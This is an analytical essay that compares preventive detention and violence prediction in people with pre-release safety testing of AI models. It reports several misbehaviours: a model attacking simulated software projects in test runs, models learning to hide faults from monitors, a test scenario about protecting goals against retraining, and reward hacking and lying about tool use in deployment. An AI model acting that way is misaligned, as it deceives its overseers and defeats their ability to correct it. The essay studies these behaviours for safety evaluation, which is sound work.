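In *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness*, Slobogin (2003) considers four objections to preventive detention: that predictions are unreliable, that detention is disguised punishment, that it violates the principle of legality (which requires clear rules laid down in advance), and that it is dehumanizing. He concludes that none justifies a complete ban. His *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing* (2011) sets out the conditions he would impose instead. The person must have committed a crime or done something that makes one imminent. The risk must be proportionate to the restraint, and the state must choose the mildest measure that works and review it periodically. Outside the criminal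 justice system, the state may detain only people whom even a serious threat of punishment would not deter.

The state must wait for a person to act before detaining him, however good its prediction is. Slobogin gives the example of a psychopath in a gang that has sworn to defend its territory. We might be nearly certain that he will soon be violent, but the state would still have to wait for him to do something. Otherwise it could detain people for conditions they can hardly avoid, such as being young, poor or mentally ill.

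Slobogin also answers the charge that detention denies people's dignity. In the system he proposes, a court has already convicted the offender and so held him responsible. The offender would then receive therapy that teaches him that he can change his behavior and must answer for its consequences. This is a good answer for convicted offenders, whom Slobogin mainly has in mind, but it doesn't apply to people the state detains before any conviction.

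Ferzan (2011), in *Beyond Crime and Commitment*, draws on the ethics of self-defense. If a man comes at you with a knife, you may use force before he strikes, because his own conduct has made him liable to it. In the same way, Ferzan argues, a dangerous person who begins a course of criminal conduct gives the state a right to stop him, even if he has not yet done anything that deserves much punishment. Walen (2011), in *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention*, starts from the principle that the state may take away someone's liberty only for reasons that respect his status as an autonomous person. He thinks long-term detention of some convicted people can meet this test, because a just punishment can include temporarily losing the immunity to preventive detention that everyone else has.

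Both arguments answer the objection by pointing to a choice the person has already made. That makes them more persuasive than the comparison with quarantine, but they cover fewer cases. Ferzan's applies only to someone who has begun to act, and Walen's only to someone a court has convicted.

Neither works for a model, which never had an immunity to forfeit by misbehaving. In AISI's 499 runs, GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software projects in 60 and behaved acceptably in the other 439. If 499 people had taken the test, it would be clearly unjust to detain them all for what 60 had done. But the same weights produced every run and are used in every copy of the model, so the 60 attacks are evidence about every copy. The nearest equivalent to Ferzan's proposal is a monitor that halts a single task once an attack has begun and leaves the other copies working.

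### Whether an accusation should make a difference

Mayson asks whether the state may detain an accused person at a lower level of risk than it would need to detain anyone else. She imagines a state that checks the criminal records of everyone who visits its Department of Motor Vehicles and briefly detains those with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would be appalled. Yet 16% is also the chance of rearrest among defendants whom one Florida risk tool rates high-risk, and bail reformers want courts to use such tools to decide whom to detain.

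Mayson concludes that the risk threshold for detention should be the same for defendants as for everyone else, which she calls the parity principle. If a certain level of risk would not justify detaining a visitor to the motor vehicle office, it does not justify detaining a defendant either. The principle allows preventive detention, which she thinks a high enough risk can justify for anybody. It also allows a judge to treat the charge as evidence of danger.

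Someone who rejects parity needs to explain why a charge matters apart from being evidence. Probable guilt is a weak reason to give defendants less protection, because fewer than 70% of felony arrests in the United States lead to a conviction, and the state normally can't take away someone's liberty because of their guilt until it has proved that guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

Larry Laudan and Ronald Allen argue that if a state releases a dangerous defendant from custody, it is responsible for what he does. Mayson replies with the example of a nurse who leaves quarantine after working with Ebola patients and commits an assault the following week. The state released her too, but nobody would blame it, because it had no right to keep her. Laudan and Allen therefore assume that the state has a right to detain the defendant, which is what they need to prove. A more practical argument is that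 defendants are cheaper to detain than other people, because the police already have them in custody. Mayson assumes an arrest costs $900, while holding the average felony defendant until trial costs about $40,300, so the saving seldom makes a difference.

The parity principle seems right about the risk that a particular person poses. But it gives less weight to the danger that the government will abuse its power, and that danger is the best reason for requiring an arrest. Mayson considers the related point that pretrial detention has a natural end and is therefore less likely to expand. She thinks this advantage is small, since a legislature could also set a time limit on detaining other people. The advantage is probably larger than she allows, because she concedes that nobody could be sure the state would keep to that limit.

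The case for parity is stronger for models than for people, because the worry about screening everybody doesn't apply to models. Two models that pose the same risk should be treated with the same caution, even if only one of them has attracted suspicion. This is a further reason not to judge each new model only by whether it improves on the last. If GPT-6.1 Astra was too dangerous to release, any older model that posed an equal or greater risk was too dangerous to leave in service. GPT-5.6 Sol is an obvious candidate to check, given how badly it did on OpenAI's honeypot test. However, withdrawing a model disrupts the work of customers who rely on it, which could easily do more harm, relative to the benefit, than an arrest does.

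### What a false alarm costs, and who pays

If detention is wrong because it ignores someone's ability to choose, whether the same objection applies to a model depends on whether the model chooses. Given identical instructions, GPT-6 Astra attacked in some runs and not in others. The difference came partly from the randomness in how a language model picks each word, which isn't much like a person deciding against a robbery. But the model attacked far less often when the instructions were clearer, so it does respond to something like reasons. Some philosophers think free choice is just the ability to respond to reasons, and they might accept a weak form of the objection here. On that view, a developer should try clear instructions before restrictions, which is sensible anyway because instructions take little effort to write.

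One of Meyerson's objections to predicting crime is also weaker when applied to a model. According to Slobogin, she argues that even if 75% of a group will reoffend, it makes no sense to say that a particular member has a 75% risk, because the members differ in ways nobody has measured. Slobogin replies that judgments of guilt rely on generalizations too. Testers can largely avoid the problem by running the same model hundreds of times instead of inferring its behavior from that of similar models, though their tests may still not resemble real use.

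Restraint might instead be wrong because it takes away someone's liberty. A person in jail loses months of life that nobody can give back, and perhaps a job and a home. A developer can store a model's weights for a year and then run them, and the model will behave as it would have before. Meanwhile, other copies can keep working inside the company. If a model has any interest in continuing as it is, the measures that threaten that interest are deleting the weights or retraining them without keeping the original.

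Of the objections to preventive detention, unfairness to the innocent applies best to AI models, but the innocent parties are people rather than the model. If OpenAI was wrong about GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers had to use an older model for some weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and the company lost the income. A false alarm about a model's hacking ability could do more harm, because people who defend computer systems would have to wait for a tool that finds their security flaws. These losses are real, but going without a product is a far smaller wrong than going to jail, and a developer can reasonably weigh it against the harm it hopes to prevent. Cancelling a release should therefore require less certainty than locking someone up.

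### Whether models have interests that count

All this assumes that a model has no important interests of its own, which is in dispute. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its Claude models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. On 8 October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward them, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The ban took effect on 12 November and applies only in extreme cases. It exempts research, and users may still lose their temper with a model or write dark fiction with it.

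Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he later called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous". He argues that models will become very hard to control if developers tell them in training that their welfare matters.

The best case for the ban is that users would lose almost nothing, and it would prevent a serious wrong if models turn out to be able to suffer. Suleyman's two claims need separate answers, because a model could be able to suffer and also become harder to control once it had learned that its suffering mattered. The danger he describes is a reason to be careful about what goes into models' training, but it isn't evidence that they lack feelings. A rule for users can be adopted without telling the model anything, although later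 models may well learn about it from news coverage.

Whether a model can suffer matters less for false alarms than one might expect. If Claude can suffer, a ban on cruelty would protect it from bad conversations, whereas keeping it off the market would only mean that it had fewer conversations of any kind. It is hard to see that as an injury comparable to prison. The uncertainty matters more for deletion and for tests that might be distressing, and it is one argument for promising to preserve retired models.

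### The incentive to hide

Restricting models on suspicion might also defeat its own purpose. A model that expects its developer to restrict it for looking suspicious has a reason to hide whatever looks suspicious. Tests then reveal less, and forecasts get worse. Slobogin similarly argues that if the state could detain people for risk factors alone, even the law-abiding would feel pressure to avoid anything officials associate with risk, however innocent.

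The argument is strongest for harmless models, because acting on mere suspicion gives them a reason to hide any odd trait that testers might misread. A model that is going to misbehave has a reason to hide it under any rule, since a developer who waits for solid proof would stop it too.

One reply is that a model can respond to this incentive only if it has goals beyond its current task and knows how its developer makes decisions, which may be true of few models so far. But anyone who relies on this reply must also give up on deterring models with the threat of restriction, since deterrence requires the same foresight.

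Training can also produce concealment without any foresight. Suppose a monitor catches three-quarters of a model's dishonest answers, and training gives those answers low scores. The remaining quarter still score well, so the model may learn to avoid only the kinds of dishonesty the monitor can detect. Baum (2026) argues in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that alignment training selects for conditional compliance and cannot instill norms. The first claim plausibly describes a tendency, but the second is much stronger and hard to test, because a model that always behaves well looks the same to an observer as one that behaves well only under observation.

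If concealment comes mainly from training, the incentive argument counts more against retraining a model on the test it failed than against cancelling its release, because cancelling doesn't change the model's weights. But a developer that keeps discarding models that fail will, over several generations, favor models that pass, regardless of why they pass.

Models may also learn concealment from what people write about them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) presents evidence that discussion of AI can be self-fulfilling, making models more or less aligned. In one of its test questions, a model whose training seems designed to remove its misaligned behavior must choose between subtly protecting its goals and letting the training change them. Douglas mentions a similar claim that people whom courts label high-risk come to see themselves that way and become more likely to reoffend.

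The people who test models also have incentives. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model the problem with the economics of law enforcement. A "solver" gains from giving a persuasive but incorrect answer, and an "auditor" weighs the effort of checking against the benefit of catching it. Stronger penalties deter the solver but also reduce the pressure to audit, presumably because there is less left to find. Staff at a company could also check less carefully, in their case because one bad result can cancel a release that took months of work. This may be a more serious problem than secretive models, because it can happen without anyone behaving unusually.

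A better response to these incentives is to change what the model or the tester stands to gain. A developer could avoid the incentives altogether by never acting on suspicion, but then there would be little point in running the tests. Agarwal and colleagues propose to keep adjusting the rewards for both solver and auditor, because a solver can learn to fool a monitor that never changes. A developer could also promise milder treatment to a model that discloses its own faults, so that concealment is no longer its best option. But the model would have to believe the promise, and testers routinely deceive models, as AISI did in its hacking exercise.

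## How accurate have predictions of dangerousness in people been?

Whether the state should detain someone on a prediction depends partly on how often such predictions come true. This is hard to find out. If a psychiatrist says that a patient will attack somebody and a court locks him up, the attack doesn't happen, whether or not the psychiatrist was right. Similarly, nobody can check how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved with customers, because it never reached them.

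When psychiatrists fail to predict violence, the mistake is easy to see. Steadman's *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* describes four men who had passed through mental hospitals and then the courts of Albany County, New York, in 1973 and 1974. Police arrested two of them for killing someone, a third killed himself in jail, and the fourth ranted at a judge for 20 minutes. A local newspaper suggested that psychiatrists who couldn't recognize dangerous patients should not have jobs that required it. The newspaper could not have reported on patients who were held but would have been harmless if released, because nobody knew who they were. A psychiatrist who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to predict violence too often.

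### Patients whom the courts released

Ordinary releases are a poor test of these predictions because hospitals mostly release patients they consider safe. Sometimes a court orders the release or transfer of a whole group of patients whom doctors have called dangerous, which comes much closer to an experiment.

The best-known case began with Johnnie Baxstrom, whom New York kept in an institution for the criminally insane after his maximum sentence had run out. In 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the state had denied him equal protection by not giving him a new hearing on whether he was dangerous. New York then had to move 967 patients from its maximum-security hospitals to ordinary mental hospitals. Steadman (2000) writes in *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence* that two psychiatrists had certified each of them as mentally ill and dangerous. The patients had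 spent an average of 14 years in prisons and secure hospitals. Monahan recounts in *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior* that the ordinary hospitals prepared for them by setting up secure wards and teaching the staff judo.

The judo training proved largely unnecessary. Over the next four and a half years, only 20% of the patients assaulted anybody, even counting attacks that caused no injury. The state sent just 24 of the 967 back to a secure hospital. Researchers also followed 121 patients living in the community for an average of two and a half years. Nine were convicted of crimes, and only one of those convictions was for a violent act.

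These results don't prove that the psychiatrists were wrong when they first committed the patients. People tend to become less violent with age, and many of these patients had grown old in custody. Most were also moved to another hospital instead of being freed immediately, so the staff may have prevented some assaults. But New York was still holding all 967 as dangerous in 1966, and the state should have noticed if age had made them safer.

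In Pennsylvania, 438 patients left secure custody as a result of a 1971 federal court decision, *Dixon v. Attorney General*. Within about four years, 14% of them had injured or tried to injure someone, a rate Monahan considers remarkably close to New York's.

The two releases suggest that most of the predictions were wrong, but they don't show whether the doctors had any skill at predicting dangerousness. To judge that, we would need to compare the patients with others whom the same doctors had called safe. Three studies from the same period include this comparison.

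| Group | Outcome counted | Among those predicted dangerous | Among those predicted safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, *Baxstrom* patients | Any assault in 4½ years | 20% | No such group |
| Pennsylvania, *Dixon* patients | Behavior injurious to others in 4 years | 14% | No such group |
| Massachusetts, mostly sex offenders | Serious assault in 5 years | 35% | 8% |
| Maryland, Patuxent Institution | Any new offense in 3 years | 39–46% | 7% |
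| New York, defendants unfit for trial | Arrest for a violent crime in 3 years | 14% | 16% |

The Massachusetts and Maryland figures that make the clinicians look fairly accurate come from unfair comparisons. Steadman points out that 82 of the "safe" patients in Massachusetts had been in treatment for so long that they were free for only 5 to 11 months of the follow-up. At least 18 of the 49 "dangerous" patients had 18 to 24 months in which to offend. In Maryland, the patients whom the staff recommended for release continued to get treatment on parole.

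The study of New York defendants is the most informative of the five. Two court-appointed psychiatrists assessed whether each defendant was dangerous, and researchers then tracked both groups through hospital and arrest records. They found no significant difference between the groups on any measure of violence. Police arrested only 24 of the released defendants for violent crimes, so the study could easily have missed modest skill at predicting violence on the psychiatrists' part, though probably not a large amount.

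### *Barefoot v. Estelle*

In 1978 a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. He could receive a death sentence only if the same jury found a probability that he would commit further violent crimes and be a continuing threat to society. The prosecution called two psychiatrists who had never examined him. Each listened to a long hypothetical description of a man with Barefoot's history, which included four earlier convictions, all for nonviolent offenses. One of the psychiatrists, James Grigson, put this man "above ten" on a ten-point scale of sociopaths and said there was a "one hundred percent and absolute" chance of future violence. After an hour, the jury gave the answers that required a death sentence.

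Barefoot's lawyers argued on appeal that psychiatrists cannot predict dangerousness and should not testify about it. The American Psychiatric Association, the profession's main body in the United States, agreed and estimated that psychiatrists' predictions of long-term violence are wrong two times out of three.

The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the sentence, 6–3, in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). The majority did not dispute the estimate, but observed that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time". It reasoned that judges and parole boards have to predict behavior anyway, and that if jurors may do so without help, it makes little sense to stop psychiatrists from offering an opinion. The defense can cross-examine them and call its own experts, and the jury can decide whom to believe.

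Justice Harry Blackmun replied in dissent that psychiatrists have no special skill at predicting dangerousness. He wrote that a layperson with the relevant statistics would do at least as well, but that jurors give extra weight to anything that sounds scientific. *Their Futures, So Full of Dread* (Perlin, 2024) calls the ruling the most roundly criticized criminal procedure decision in modern history.

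The majority was right that courts can't avoid making predictions. But that is a reason to give jurors the statistics, from which they would have learned that someone like Barefoot had perhaps a one in three chance of further violence, rather than let them hear that the chance was 100%. The majority also put a lot of trust in cross-examination, which had not worked well at Barefoot's trial. When his lawyer raised the studies of psychiatrists' errors, Grigson said that only a small minority of psychiatrists accepted them, and that the American Psychiatric Association did not. The defense called no expert to contradict him.

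Texas executed Barefoot in 1984, so nobody can know whether Grigson was right about him. Researchers have instead studied the prison records of others who received similar predictions, many of whom later had their death sentences lifted:

- The Death Penalty Information Center reports on 155 Texas cases in which experts for the prosecution had predicted future danger. Eight of the inmates (5%) went on to commit an assault that caused more than a minor injury, and 31 had no disciplinary record at all.
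- Cunningham, Sorensen and colleagues (2011) followed 111 former death row inmates whom Texas juries had judged dangerous. On death row, where they spent about ten years on average, 3.6% committed a serious assault. Among the general prison population, over about eight more years, 4.5% did.
- Marquart, Ekland-Olson and Sorensen, in *Gazing into the Crystal Ball*, examined 92 Texas prisoners whose death sentences had become life sentences. Most were model inmates, but two killed again.
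- Reidy, Sorensen and Cunningham, in *Probability of Criminal Acts of Violence*, looked at 115 murderers in Oregon over an average of 15 years. Violence in prison had no relation to what their juries had predicted.

The usual alternative to execution was a life sentence, so any danger most of these men posed would have been in prison, though they might have been much more violent outside, without guards watching them. Both psychiatrists in Barefoot's case had said that he would be a threat in prison too. The Oregon study is the strongest evidence against the predictions, because it includes prisoners whom juries had declined to call dangerous. The Texas studies mainly show that serious assaults were rare.

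### Statistical tools

Most of these predictions were based on somebody's opinion. Researchers have since developed more than 400 tools that score a person on a fixed list of facts, such as age and past violence. With an actuarial tool, the score alone determines the estimate of risk. With structured professional judgment, a clinician rates the items on the list and then forms an overall view. Roychowdhury and Adshead (2014), in *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention*, prefer structured professional judgment on ethical grounds. Mossman (2000) reports in *Assessing the Risk of Violence* that simple formulas are usually more accurate than a clinician's unaided judgment.

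The usual measure of a tool's accuracy is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the probability that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who later became violent a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. The curve plots the share of people who became violent that the tool flags against the share of people who didn't that it flags, as the cut-off score changes. A coin toss would get 0.5, and a perfect tool would get 1. The AUC is useful for comparing tools because it doesn't depend on how common violence is or where anyone sets the cut-off.

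*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools, covering 10,460 patients leaving secure hospitals. For violent reoffending, the pooled AUCs of the four best-studied tools ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. An AUC of 0.7 means that if one patient who reoffended violently is compared with one who did not, the tool scores the reoffender as higher risk seven times out of ten. The tool with the highest AUC was a list of ten items about a patient's history, taken from a 20-item tool that performed about as well. The other items, about the patient's current state and future plans, therefore seem to have added little.

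The reviewers rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias. They concede that their checklist was designed for general medicine and may be too strict for research on crime. But only one study reported calibration, which is whether the predicted probabilities match what happens, and that is a serious fault by any standard. If a tool doubled everyone's estimated risk, its AUC would stay the same because the order of the scores wouldn't change, but a judge who relied on its percentages would be badly misled.

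A broader analysis by Seena Fazel and colleagues in 2012 pooled 73 samples with 24,827 people. The median positive predictive value for violence was about 41%, so in a typical sample roughly six in ten of the people a tool flagged had no recorded violence afterwards. The 41% figure is only a little better than the American Psychiatric Association's earlier estimate that clinicians were right one time in three, although the two figures come from different populations. In *A Critical Review of Research Methods*, Pistone (2012) argued in response that psychologists would predict violence better if they also considered personality traits.

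Some of the six in ten may not have been false alarms. Nearly all the studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed relied on criminal records, which miss unreported violence. The reviewers also note that a hospital may supervise a high-risk patient more closely and so prevent the violence it expected. A prediction that didn't come true might therefore still have been useful. Nobody has worked out how many false alarms these two effects explain, and it would be rash to assume they explain most.

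### What happens when a tool meets new people

Tools for predicting violence usually do worse on new people than on the people whose records were used to build them. With enough possible risk factors to choose from, some will correlate with violence in any one sample by chance, and those correlations don't carry over to the next sample.

The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, a large American project, followed psychiatric patients after they left hospital. In 2000 Steadman described a tool that he and his colleagues were developing from its data on 939 patients. The tool is a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question. It had an AUC of 0.82, but Mossman warned the same year that this was almost certainly too high, because the team had tested the tool on the same patients whose data they had used to build it.

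He seems to have been right. The team went on to combine ten such trees and test the result on new patients. The combined model predicted that 64% of the high-risk group would be violent within 20 weeks of leaving hospital, and 35% were. It predicted 1% for the low-risk group, and 9% were violent. The AUC was 0.63. The team then decided that its definition of violence had been too narrow. For example, it had excluded a fistfight on the hospital grounds minutes after a patient's discharge, because nobody knew whether the victim was hurt. A wider definition raised the high-risk figure to 49%. That may well be closer to the truth, but the team changed the definition after seeing the results, so 35% is the safer number.

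The same caution applies to newer work with machine learning. *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.87 for predicting violence among hospital patients with schizophrenia. The model combines each patient's history with weekly ratings by nurses, who may notice that someone has stopped sleeping or is getting angrier. However, all 346 patients came from one hospital in China, including those the researchers set aside at the start to test the model. Testing on separate patients reduces the role of luck but can't show how well the model would work at another hospital. The task was also easier than most, because more than a third of the patients were violent by the study's definition, which included raising a fist and breaking windows, and the model only had to predict violence during a hospital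 stay.

Statistical predictions can improve on the decisions people make now without being very accurate. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases and compared it with the judges. They could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they relied on the fact that some judges are stricter than others despite seeing similar defendants. To compare the algorithm's choices with a stricter judge's, they started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behavior was on record. The algorithm then selected the riskiest of these to jail as well, until the total share jailed matched the stricter judge's.

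"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that using an algorithm to decide which defendants to jail before trial could cut crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to about 42% without more crime. The result is impressive, and the method cleverly works around the lack of data on what jailed defendants would have done if released. But "crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, which is the risk that New York law told judges to consider. The figures also come from a simulation in which the algorithm made every decision, whereas real judges can overrule an algorithm, sometimes for good reasons that it doesn't take into account.

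### Whether false alarms mean a bad test

Defenders of prediction rightly point out that a test can be good even if most of its alarms are false. When violence is rare, even an excellent test will flag more harmless people than dangerous ones, as the earlier calculation with 10,000 models showed. Mossman illustrates this with an airport metal detector that sounds for 99.9% of passengers with a gun and stays silent for 90% of those without one. If one passenger in a thousand is armed, then out of a million passengers the detector catches 999 of the 1,000 with guns and also sounds for 99,900 who have none. About 99% of its alarms are false, even though it misses only one armed passenger.

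Mossman applied the same reasoning to the early studies of psychiatrists. In Massachusetts, about two-thirds of the patients whom clinicians called dangerous committed no serious assault. But only 11% of all the patients in the study committed one, so those called dangerous were about three times as likely as average to be violent. He converted the results of four early studies into AUCs and got an average of 0.67, which is within the range that Ogonah and colleagues later found for modern tools. This probably overstates the clinicians' accuracy a little, since he did not adjust the Massachusetts figures for the patients' unequal time at liberty. Even so, it suggests that the clinicians were more accurate than "wrong two times out of three" implies.

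Low base rates can't explain the poor accuracy found in every study. For the New York defendants, Mossman gives an AUC of 0.48, which is no better than chance, and base rates don't affect the AUC. Low base rates don't excuse Grigson's claims of certainty either, because an expert who knows that violence is rare should give a lower probability.

More importantly, the reply is only a defense of the test, and doesn't justify detaining people because of the result. A false alarm at the airport delays a passenger for a minute or two while a search settles whether he has a gun. Nothing comparable can settle whether a patient is dangerous, and detaining him removes the best chance of finding out. If two out of three detainees would have hurt nobody, those two lose their liberty needlessly, whether the cause is a poor test or a low base rate.

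Mossman doubts that even a better tool would help much with decisions about patients. He imagines using one with an AUC of 0.83 on 320 patients, a quarter of whom will be seriously violent. A single cut-off gives a high-risk group of 120, half of whom will be violent, and a low-risk group of 200, of whom 10% will be. Few clinicians would feel able to ignore a 10% risk. With stricter cut-offs, the tool finds 36 patients with a 75% risk and 96 with a 4% risk. The 188 in between have a 26% risk, about what anyone would have guessed without the tool. He thinks a tool would need to be almost infallible, with an AUC of around 0.99, before clinicians would be comfortable treating the groups very differently.

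This seems too pessimistic about mild measures. A clinic with 36 places for intensive follow-up would do far better to offer them to the 36 patients at highest risk than to choose patients at random, and a patient who didn't need the extra visits would lose little. Detention is much harder to justify, even for this group, because nine of the 36 would be locked up over violence they would not have committed.

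## How well do tests before release forecast how a model behaves in use?

A developer can check a prediction about a model by counting how often it misbehaves after release and comparing the count with what the tests suggested. Most safety tests don't allow this comparison, because they measure how a model copes with difficult cases, not how often it will go wrong in ordinary use.

### Why a test score is not a rate of misbehavior

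*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares one of OpenAI's usual safety tests with what its models later did in ChatGPT. The test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real messages to which earlier models responded badly. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe answer to 16.9% of the prompts about violence. In real use, only 13.7 of every 100,000 replies contained disallowed violent content, a rate about 1,200 times lower.

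The test is still useful because hard prompts quickly show how a model fails, whereas testers who relied on ordinary conversations would have to read about 7,000 replies to find one failure of this kind. But a developer can't use a single factor to convert test scores into rates of failure in real use, because the test exaggerates the rate by a factor of about 60 for sexual content and about 150 for hate. For extremism, GPT-5.4 made no errors on the test, yet 4.6 of every 100,000 real replies broke the rules.

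Hand-picked prompts also tend to make a new model look better than it is. If testers collect prompts on which the old model failed, a new model that is no better overall will still do better on them, because many of its failures will be on other prompts. OpenAI concedes something similar about its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules). It expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse on them than GPT-6 Astra because the prompts had been written to defeat earlier models. This is a problem for a company that seems to decide on releases by comparing each model with the last.

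A test with realistic prompts can still overstate how often a model will misbehave in use. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios designed to tempt them to misbehave. In one, a user claims experience with startups to make the model withdraw its criticism of a flawed business plan. Human raters found a sample of the scenarios fairly realistic, giving them 4.1 out of 5 on average. The models passed between 43% and 90% of the scenarios. Even the lowest-scoring model does not misbehave in most of its conversations, because such situations are much rarer in ordinary use than in the test.

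A test can also miss a problem altogether. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which extra training to make models sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice. Yet these models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's alternative, deployment simulation, starts from what users have actually asked:

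1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove information that could identify the users.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. The researchers fix a definition of each kind of misbehavior and the instructions for a grader, which is another language model that labels the replies. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
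5. After the release, they run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

Only the reply is simulated, so nobody has to guess what users will ask.

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others cover misaligned behavior, such as a model claiming to have finished a task it hasn't done. They used the GPT-5 conversations to make the first forecast, so they could test forecasts only for the three later models.

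The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues publicly registered their predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day, so the final predictions were still made without knowledge of the outcome.

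The sample leaves out business customers, outside developers, and any conversation with an attached file. The results are best read as describing ordinary ChatGPT users who let OpenAI learn from their conversations.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. If a fault occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both off by a factor of 1.5. That was the median error, so half of the forecasts were at least that close. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

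Knowing whether a fault will become more or less common may be enough for a decision about a release. Among types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

The percentages make the simulation's lead look larger than it is, because they stand for only 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts got wrong concern extremism. Every model had a perfect score there, so the test predicted no change, and Williams and colleagues counted that as a miss. It is fair to fault a test that has become too easy, but without extremism the simulation is right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. With small changes included, the simulation is right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging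 Prompts in 16. This broader comparison is more relevant to a developer, who can't know before the release which rates will change a lot.

The hardest method to beat was assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this method in 11 of 20 categories. The researchers also scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of cases they later observed, and on this score the simulation was no better overall. The p-value was 0.66, so if neither method were better, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two times in three.

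A forecast of no change was bound to do well, because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. In the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than that forecast in 8. A forecast of no change can also never provide warning that a new model is worse, which is the main reason to want a forecast.

Some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4 were as follows, in cases per 100,000 replies:

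| Fault | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
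| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The overall score depends heavily on three of these rows. The simulation's success with lies about tools almost exactly offsets its failure with made-up facts. It still did worse than the assumption of no change, mostly because of calculator hacking, and the two would have roughly tied without that row.

Calculator hacking is when the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what the developer wanted. The simulation predicted that it would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 21 times higher. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

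Williams and colleagues found that their audit of simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. It was the only important new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT during the whole period. So the method can discover a fault and still give a badly wrong estimate of how common it will be. One fairly common fault, found in hindsight, is weak evidence that the audit would catch the next one.

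After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in their analysis that had both favored the simulation. With the mistakes corrected, the simulation estimated rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, down from 8. They published both versions of the analysis, which makes the rest of their figures easier to trust.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The users' messages then matched real use exactly, so any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment. The simulated environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been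 off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search run weeks later can return different pages.

OpenAI regards this as good news, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. That seems right for the models in the study, which came out within about seven months of each other and were probably used in much the same way. It may not hold for a model with new abilities, because old conversations don't contain requests that nobody yet thought worth making. Williams and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that the method would still work for such a model.

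In a typical category, the rate the researchers were trying to predict also varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, perhaps partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the models' standing instructions. The researchers concluded that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations.

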